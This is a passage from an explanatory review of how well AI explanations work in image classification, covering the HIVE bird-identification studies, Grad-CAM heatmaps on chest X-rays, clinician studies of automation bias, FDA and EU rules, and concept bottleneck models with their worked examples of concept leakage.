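Some of the same researchers had already measured whether explanations like these help people notice mistakes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 small studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site. They tested real output from four methods:

- Grad-CAM adds a heatmap to an existing image model.
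- BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the image and shows it as a heatmap, and its prediction is the category with the most evidence.
- ProtoPNet works as described above.
- ProtoTree follows a decision tree, checking at each branch whether a prototype is present in the photo.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photo, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for bird photos:

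| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct prediction picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers photos that the model classified correctly. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model's first choice was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct species only 26.4% of the time.

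Suppose an app is right about 80 birds in 100, and a user accepts its answers at the Grad-CAM rates. She accepts 58 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so 81% of the answers she accepts are right. That is hardly better than the 80% she would get by accepting every answer, and she rejects 22 right answers. At the ProtoPNet rates, just under 85% of the answers she accepts are right.

HIVE shows that the explanations contained little that helped laypeople tell right predictions from wrong ones. It does not show that the explanations caused people to accept wrong predictions. Showing that would require a comparison group that saw no explanations, and because the species names were hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge.

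Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it instead. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. Participants rated their understanding of the method between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after seeing how they had scored.

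For the prototype methods, participants also rated how similar the matched image parts looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. A prototype explanation can therefore accurately show which parts the model matched and still leave people unable to see why it matched them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the scores that prototype models use to reach a decision. Participants did not see the whole explanation. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one species has ten prototypes, each with its source photo, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight, and ProtoTree can take ten decisions to reach an answer. But HIVE's designers simplified both after trying them on pilot participants, who found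 the full ProtoTree overwhelming. A phone app would have to simplify them too.

### Why preference and benefit diverge

The Merlin users preferred explanations that resembled their own reasoning. This resemblance makes an explanation plausible, but a model can produce an equally plausible match for the wrong species, since many wrens have similar wings. The explanation format also did not determine how well people did in HIVE. ProtoPNet separated right from wrong predictions best in the agreement task, while ProtoTree, which also uses prototypes, did worst in both tasks.

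The mock-ups were also tidier than real explanations. A person chose which parts of the bird to match, whereas real methods often pick parts that a birder would ignore. Participants who said that a heatmap revealed the mistake in the wren photo already knew the identification was wrong, which they would not know in the field.

A developer can use mock-ups to find out whether people understand a format, what they would use it for and what annoys them before building anything. Mock-ups cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because there is no model behind them. They also cannot show whether users would catch more errors, which takes an experiment with real predictions, some of them wrong.

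HIVE may underestimate what birdwatchers can do. Its participants were mostly not birders, and they had no species names, locations or reference photos, all of which Merlin's users had. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same interviews, reports that participants said they trusted the app in general but checked individual answers before accepting them. HIVE also did not test whether explanations teach people to identify birds, which is why most of the Merlin users wanted them.

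### What later experiments add

Showing users examples from several likely species seems to help them spot the model's mistakes. Usually they see only photos of the species that the model has named, and these often look right even when the model is wrong, because it chose a similar species. In an experiment described in *PCNN* (2023), participants who saw several species accepted 65% of predictions, compared with 85% for those who saw only one. Their accuracy in telling right predictions from wrong ones was also higher, at 64.6% compared with 54.6%. On wrong predictions alone, it was 49% compared with 22%, so they still missed about half the errors. Some species are nearly impossible for a layperson to check. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), for example, 17 users failed to reject "common tern" as the name of a Forster's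 tern.

The most informative recent test that used named concepts is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In it, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, some with help from a model that was right on 80% of photos. People working alone got 73% right. Those who saw the model's answer got 79%, and those who also saw which of six features it had detected, such as a striped chest, got 82%. Those who could correct the features and watch the answer change got 83%. The differences between the three groups with AI help were not statistically significant.

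Compared with people working alone, all three groups did significantly better when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. About a third of the people who could correct features never did. The others reached 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the answer, though they may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference in a parallel experiment with fraudulent emails.

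Their sparrow model was a small classifier trained for the task, so the experiment says little about people who use a general-purpose assistant to identify a bird. Other recent papers apply the same formats to newer vision models but mostly ask people for their opinions:

- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people chose which of four heatmaps was the clearest and most accurate explanation.
- *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers whether they agreed with statements about concept explanations, using only images that the models had classified correctly. Such a survey cannot reveal whether the explanations help with errors.
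- *ProDG* (2026) combined ratings of prototypes with a task in which people chose the explanation that better matched an image. They did worse on birds than on everyday objects.
- *Tell me why* (2025) checked whether each prototype stood for one recognisable thing. One of them matched a bird's breast in every sample, but the paper acknowledges that clinical use would call for a study like HIVE.

Cost is a poor excuse for stopping at opinions. HIVE's distinction study of Grad-CAM, with 50 participants, cost $70.

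### What the users asked for

Before the interviewers showed any mock-ups, the Merlin users asked for several things simpler than the explanations in these experiments. Eight wanted to know how confident the app was. One suggested that it name only the family, such as wrens, when it was unsure of the species. Others wanted to know when the app tends to fail, and some had tried to find out by playing it imitations of birds or removing the location from a photo.

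Four people wanted more specific answers. If several birds are singing in a recording, Merlin could mark the seconds in which it detected each species, or show whether it detected a song or an alarm call. The user could then replay that part and compare it with a reference recording. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of explanation because it makes the answer easier to check.

Participants wanted explanations of photos to give a few distinctive features in the language birders use. Kim and colleagues used this to design an explanation for Merlin. The app would draw boxes on the user's photo, and tapping a box would show the matching prototype with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Experts and users would help choose the prototypes and leave out uninteresting ones like feet. Scores would be optional. The design suits what users said they liked, but the boxes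 would explain the identification only if the model worked by matching those parts.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can teach people about birds. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people who had failed to match a bird to its species tried again with highlights on the regions that an AI model relied on, which helped them correct their mistakes. People did much worse when too many regions were highlighted, and said they could not make sense of the clutter.

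Corrections from users also look feasible. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) trained a ProtoPNet on photos with misleading colored patches and asked crowd workers to remove the prototypes that had learned to detect the patches. Of the 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly had. The study discarded 20 submissions that found too few of these or removed too many good prototypes, so a developer would have to check users' corrections.

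Advice on taking a better photo may be the easiest request to meet. One participant wanted to know what to change in a picture so that the app would identify the bird correctly. An app could try brightening or cropping the photo and running the model again. Kim and colleagues point to VizWiz, a service that lets blind people photograph something and ask remote workers about it. Its developers added prompts about lighting, centering and distance, which helped users take pictures the workers could use.

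## Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Unlike Merlin's users, who saw only mock-ups, radiologists see real heatmaps at work. Software that looks for disease on chest X-rays can display a heatmap with each finding, and *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) reports that many of the large vendors use such methods to show where a disease is. The hope is that a radiologist will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image, such as a label in the corner, and will discount its finding.

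### From a gradient to a heatmap

A classifier gives each possible finding, such as pneumonia, a score. The gradient of that score is the rate at which it changes when one of the numbers going into it changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2. The software does not have to alter the pixels one by one, because a procedure called backpropagation works out all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the network. Coloring every pixel by its gradient produces the simplest heatmap:

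heat of pixel *i* = ∂(pneumonia score) / ∂(pixel *i*)

These maps tend to look speckled. They also measure how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. If a white patch on the lung has already pushed the score as high as it will go, making the patch whiter barely changes the score, so its gradient is close to zero.

The method that most medical studies use is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. By that stage the network has turned the X-ray into a stack of small grids, called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and each cell holds the strength of that pattern in one part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every channel *k* a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the channel's *Z* cells:

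αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂(score) / ∂(cell of channel k)

It then multiplies each channel *A* by its weight, adds the channels together and replaces negative results with zero:

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there are two channels with four cells each. The first channel's gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The second channel's gradients are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

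| Part of the X-ray | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values from the heatmap because these probably belong to other categories. This means a radiologist can't see evidence against pneumonia. The bottom right of this X-ray lowered the pneumonia score, but on the heatmap it looks the same as an area that made no difference.

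Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 × 14. An X-ray is often about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 140 × 140 pixels. The software blends neighboring cells, which produces the smooth colored clouds on the screen. The clouds mark a place on the X-ray, but they don't show whether the model responded to a shadow there, the edge of the heart or an old scar.

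### Whether the maps depend on the model

Heatmaps usually highlight something that looks relevant, which makes them easy to believe. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what the model has learned. It replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This removes what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains the trained network should change.

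Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the network was randomized, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

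In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images much like Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argues that the result depends on the images. With pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still respond to the model when there is more than one object to highlight. Passing doesn't establish much either, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the model used.

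Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test on chest X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) randomised the final layers of two classifiers, and the resulting maps had almost no correlation with the originals.

### Agreement with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' markings for ten conditions on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each condition, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same conditions as a human benchmark. One measure, the hit rate, was how often the hottest point of the heatmap, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline.

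Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. Small or irregularly shaped abnormalities were the hardest, as expected from such a coarse grid, but Grad-CAM outlined two conditions better than the human group. Chapagai and colleagues later used some of the same X-rays and got a hit rate of 57.5% for an ordinary convolutional network, against 88.8% for radiologists.

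For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model ranked an X-ray with a device above one without it 96.9% of the time, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either the model identified these X-rays by something other than the device, or the heatmap did not show what the model used.

Agreement with radiologists can't show whether the model or the heatmap is wrong, because it measures plausibility. Suppose a model has learned to report a collapsed lung whenever an image shows the tube that doctors insert to treat one. A heatmap that highlights the tube is faithful, but it will score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung. Saporta and colleagues also describe the opposite case, which they call the nightmare scenario, where the model uses the right part of the image but a wrong heatmap leads people to reject a good model. To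 separate these cases, someone has to edit the image, as with the duck on the pond.

### Can an odd heatmap warn of a mistake?

Some researchers already tell doctors to use heatmaps as warnings of unreliable predictions. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a breast ultrasound study, they advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap highlighted areas outside the tumor or was mostly blue.

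Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea by training two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and running them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to each other. Each made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Depending on the model and site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false, so there were many errors to catch.

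For every heatmap, the researchers calculated how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image the chest covers

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all sites, for both correct and false findings. A radiologist checking whether the heat was concentrated on the chest would nearly always have found that it was.

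They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher concentration than a randomly chosen false one. At the hospital where the models had trained, this happened 48.4% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.4% for the transformer, where guessing would give 50%. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the cutoff, distinguished them better, at 64.6% and 66.0%. Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, did not give a more consistent signal than Grad-CAM.

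In Hanoi, the convolutional network's heatmaps did carry some information (61.8%), but less than its confidence (68.5%). There, 56.6% of the network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. A warning system that combined both signals did worse than confidence alone because the researchers had tuned it at the original hospital, where concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to accompany a mistake.

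The concentration score is crude because it ignores heat on the wrong part of the lung, which a radiologist might notice. But correct findings often come with misplaced heat too. At Stanford, when the convolutional network correctly reported a condition, the hottest point missed it 31% of the time. A radiologist who rejected every finding with misplaced heat would therefore reject nearly a third of the correct ones.

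The heatmap also makes a poor second opinion because, before its negative values are removed, it is the score itself spread out over the image. Many image networks, including this one, end by averaging each channel over the whole image and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Take the two channels from the example, and let the weights be 0.5 and −0.2. The channels average 1.75 and 1.5, so the score is 0.5 × 1.75 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.575, leaving aside any constant. The four weighted sums in the table, which make up the map, also average 0.575. The map therefore accurately reflects the last step of the computation, but it contains no independent evidence about whether the score is right. It also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the value in each cell, which can depend on image regions well outside that cell's square.

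Grad-CAM is a weaker method for transformers. Its hit rate on the benchmark X-rays was 38.1%, and it agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP. This matters for vision-language models, which answer questions about an image or draft a report on it, because most of them process images with transformers. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM can produce a map for a single word of a caption or an answer. But it needs the model's gradients, and a hospital that sends images to a company's model over the internet doesn't have them. Neither classifier in the Hanoi experiment was a large vision-language model, so we don't know whether heatmaps for such models would be any better at exposing errors.

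### What doctors do with marked X-rays

Unlike these tests, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) had doctors make decisions. It recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a supposed AI assistant, which they could accept, change or reject. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Part of the study compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw a box drawn on the patient's X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

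| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes made physicians faster, and more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment might have missed an effect. The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly someone goes along with the advice. Boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the influence.

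With advice that is right three times in four, the figures work out to about 75.5% correct overall for boxes and 70.5% for comparison X-rays. A physician who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, so the advantage of the boxes seems to come mostly from physicians following the advice more often. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with beer reviews.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. Radiologists also drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, whereas real heatmaps are blurrier and often in the wrong place. In the press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal *Radiology*, Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer.

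Other experiments mostly point the same way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes one in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model, shown with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The drop came from the model's bias, which the explanations failed to reveal. Wrong advice can be even more harmful. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

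Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-ray diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation. Half of the diagnoses were wrong. On a five-point scale, participants rated heatmaps 2.73 for understandability, below no explanation at all (3.24). They rated plain boxes 3.67 and a box with a written report 4.18. About half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and they made the most mistakes with heatmaps. But each format came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so a difficult X-ray could explain why heatmaps did worst. Participants liked the box with a report best, but 32% of their diagnoses were false even with that format.

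Radiologists also criticise heatmaps when researchers ask about them. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps for a muscle disease and called the highlights "very broad and generic". Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Such distrust would offer some protection against errors if clinicians acted on it, but *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice and relied on it anyway.

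The same paper cites contrary evidence from a later study by Gaube and colleagues (2023), in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. That study concerned correct advice, however. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already read the same 912 images without the maps, and the repetition alone could have improved both their accuracy and their speed. The maps were also unusually accurate, with the hottest point on the tumor 91% of the time.

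Written explanations from a language model may work better than heatmaps. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* found that radiologists who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, with its errors left in, were more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis or a list of five. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the result concerns how useful the text was, not whether it accurately described how the model reached its diagnosis.

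### False reassurance about a single patient

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against using explanations this way at all. They think a doctor can't use current methods to decide whether to believe a model about a particular patient, and that the methods may reassure her when they shouldn't. If the heatmap highlights the lower right lung, she will tend to assume the model responded to what she sees there. The map would look the same if the model had responded to something else in that spot. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals.

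One reply is that heatmaps help developers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people could use them to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers, and that the maps could expose bias in the training data. Saporta and colleagues accept that heatmaps have helped researchers develop models, but consider them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. These views are compatible, because a developer who looks through hundreds of maps and keeps finding heat on the hospital's label has learned something about the model, even if many of the maps are misleading.

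A better reply is that a radiologist doesn't need the map to be faithful. If it draws her attention to a small nodule, she can look at the nodule and judge for herself, much as a person can trace a path through Fok and Weld's maze. This is a good argument for marking visible abnormalities, but marks don't help with a disease the model has missed, because there is normally nothing for it to mark. And the physicians who saw boxes could check the X-ray in a full medical viewer, yet when the advice was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis in less than a quarter of cases.

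The experiment at Stanford and in Hanoi supports the critics' preference for testing. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at its original hospital, but 0.8% at Stanford with the same cutoff. A doctor at Stanford could not have learned of this drop from the heatmaps, but a trial run on local patients would have revealed it quickly.

### What the rules ask software to show

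The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it later that month. The FDA's presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), explains that such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

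The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant patient information and any important unknowns. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is. Most of this information describes how well the model works in general, which is closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues asked for than to a heatmap.

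But another of the four conditions excludes any software that analyses a medical image, so no explanation can exempt an X-ray classifier. In the FDA's example, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can escape enforcement, but it remains a regulated device if it also analyses the image to produce the findings. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's page for the guidance, confirms that the FDA's existing policies still apply to devices, including those meant for patients. The guidance doesn't require device makers to explain individual findings.

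The FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. It expects this bias to be worse in emergencies, when users lack time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions may fail the independent-review condition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions count as urgent, and that the guidance covers only tools for professionals.

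The EU regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and its AI Act adds duties for devices that need approval from an outside body. Article 13 requires the developer to inform the organisation using the system, in this case the hospital. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Neither article requires a heatmap or any other specific format, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed both. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers a separate list of uses that does not include reading X-rays, so a patient cannot use it to find out why the software flagged her lung.

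### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | Heatmaps on chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Partly. Grad-CAM depends on the trained model and can match its last step exactly, but it hides evidence against a finding and does not identify what in a region mattered. |
| Can its users understand it? | Doubtful. Physicians in one small survey found heatmaps harder to understand than no explanation, and laypeople have less to go on. |
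| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Not shown. Marks on the image help when the advice is right, but there is no good evidence that they help doctors reject wrong advice. |
| Can the user act on it? | A radiologist can re-examine the marked area. She cannot correct the model, and a patient can do very little with the map. |
| Can it run in a product? | Yes, at almost no extra cost if the vendor controls the model. The error rate varies too much to quote one figure: the hottest point was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital and 5.3% of thickened lung linings at others. |

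Heatmaps are therefore already in products, but they aren't ready for deployment in the sense used here, because nobody has convincingly shown that they help the doctors who see them. A plain box is probably better for vendors that want to mark the location of a disease, because physicians find it easier to read and it doesn't suggest that they are looking at the model's reasoning.

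## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for features that people have named, such as "bone spurs" or "striped chest", and then calculates its answer from those scores. The user can therefore read what evidence the model found, whereas a heatmap on a chest X-ray shows only where the model found it. Early versions fell out of use because ordinary neural networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing that an ordinary network can work this way with little or no loss of accuracy.

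### From image to concepts to answer

The model has two parts:

concept scores = g(image)  
answer = f(concept scores)

Here *g* is an image network with one output for each concept, and *f* is a much smaller model that combines the scores. Koh and colleagues tested this design on two tasks. For knee X-rays, the model scored ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then graded the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, it scored 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and then identified the species from 200 options.

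To convert an existing network, a developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. The training images therefore need concept labels as well as the right answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the parts:

- In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and never sees *g*'s mistakes.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
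- In joint training, both learn together and minimise a combined error: error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

The developer chooses λ. If λ is small, training can improve the network's answers by making the concept scores less accurate measures of the concepts they are named after.

### A mole and three concepts

Suppose an app for dermatologists tells melanoma from harmless moles with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. One of them is a blue-white veil, a hazy patch that can be a sign of melanoma. The final layer is linear and combines the scores with the same formula as a linear probe:

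z = 2 × irregular dark blotches + 1.5 × blue-white veil − 2.5 × even color and smooth border − 1.5  
probability of melanoma = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular dark blotches | 0.9 | 2 | +1.8 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.8 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Even color and smooth border | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |

The total is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73, so the app reports melanoma. The dermatologist looks at the lesion and sees that the "veil" is a reflection from her lamp. When she sets the veil score to 0, the total falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the app reports a harmless mole. Her correction also gives her the counterfactual explanation that the app would not have reported melanoma without the veil.

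Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and some real users leave the concepts uncorrected, as in the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues.

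Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. In a knee model with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, because *f* had learned from scores that no longer matched their concept names. Many models also pass *f* raw scores, which have no fixed value for "absent" or "present". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which sets an absent concept to the 5th percentile of its scores and a present one to the 95th.

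### The price in labels and accuracy

Radiologists had already labeled the knee X-rays with the ten features, which they use to grade arthritis. The bird labels came from crowd workers and were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. Concept labels can partly offset the work of collecting them by reducing the amount of training data needed. The knee model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data.

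The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 of a grade for joint training and 0.441 for the ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, where the ordinary network got 17.5% of photographs wrong, compared with 19.9% for joint training and 24.0% for independent training. The results probably differ because doctors define the arthritis grade by the features the bottleneck predicts, while the 112 general bird attributes leave out some of what separates the 200 species.

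Named concepts also made the bird model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared in one type of place during training and in a different one during testing. This tests for the same problem as in the app that labels any photograph with water "duck". The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. A concept such as black wings applies to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of the concept.

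### When a score means more than its name

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose many of the melanoma photographs used to train the app include a ruler, because doctors measure lesions that worry them. A ruler then helps predict melanoma, so joint training can lead the network to raise the veil score whenever a ruler is in the picture.

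Two patients have lesions that look the same, each with a faint but real veil. Only one photograph includes a ruler:

| | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular dark blotches | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Even color and smooth border | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | −0.15 | 0.375 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Answer | Harmless mole | Melanoma |

The app tells both dermatologists that it found a blue-white veil. They both see the veil, so they have nothing to correct. But the two answers differ because of the ruler, which appears nowhere in the explanation. Although the final layer's arithmetic is still exact, the explanation is unfaithful because the score labelled "blue-white veil" partly reflects the presence of a ruler.

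Measuring how accurately the model detects concepts would not reveal this, since scores of 0.6 and 0.95 both count as correct when the concept is present. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the ruler's influence here, but would also discard legitimate uncertainty in the model's predictions. Koh and colleagues found that even a milder step, converting raw scores to probabilities before the final layer, raised the joint bird model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

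*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the models' concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The paper used post hoc methods, so this result may partly reflect flaws in those methods.

In a more convincing test, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced the bird concepts in a recent method called VLG-CBM with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza". The model was still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and labels it only on photographs of those species, so "bird pizza" had become another name for those species. When De Santis and colleagues had the concepts labeled on all photographs, accuracy dropped for both real and nonsense concepts.

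Such a model could show a birdwatcher a short list of sensible features that had nothing to do with its answer.

### Taking the concepts from a trained model

The list of concepts is another weak point. When developers ask a language model to propose one, it may include concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues, from the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, instead start with a trained image network and extract the concepts it has already learned:

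1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard the entries that hardly ever respond.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, sees ten images that activate an entry strongly and ten that do not. It writes a short name for the difference.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks about 1,000 images for each concept, noting whether the concept is present.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these marks, and a linear layer learns to predict the answer from the concepts.

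The new concept layer is trained on images that GPT-4.1 has checked against each concept's name. Its scores should therefore match the names more closely than if the names had been attached directly to the sparse autoencoder's entries, since a name is only a guess about what an entry responds to.

To limit leakage, the method keeps the number of concepts behind each answer small. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* reports that the model can use only five concepts for each prediction. In the paper, five is an average: the number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contribution, where a concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight. One photograph of a great grey shrike received these contributions:

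- black mask across eyes: +4.64
- gray body with white underparts: +1.75
- white wingbars on gray wings: +1.6
- dark cap with pale cheek: +0.3
- light gray body, black wings: +0.23

The top four concepts make up 97% of the listed total, and the contributions of the other 273 add up to zero. A harder photograph may need more than five concepts.

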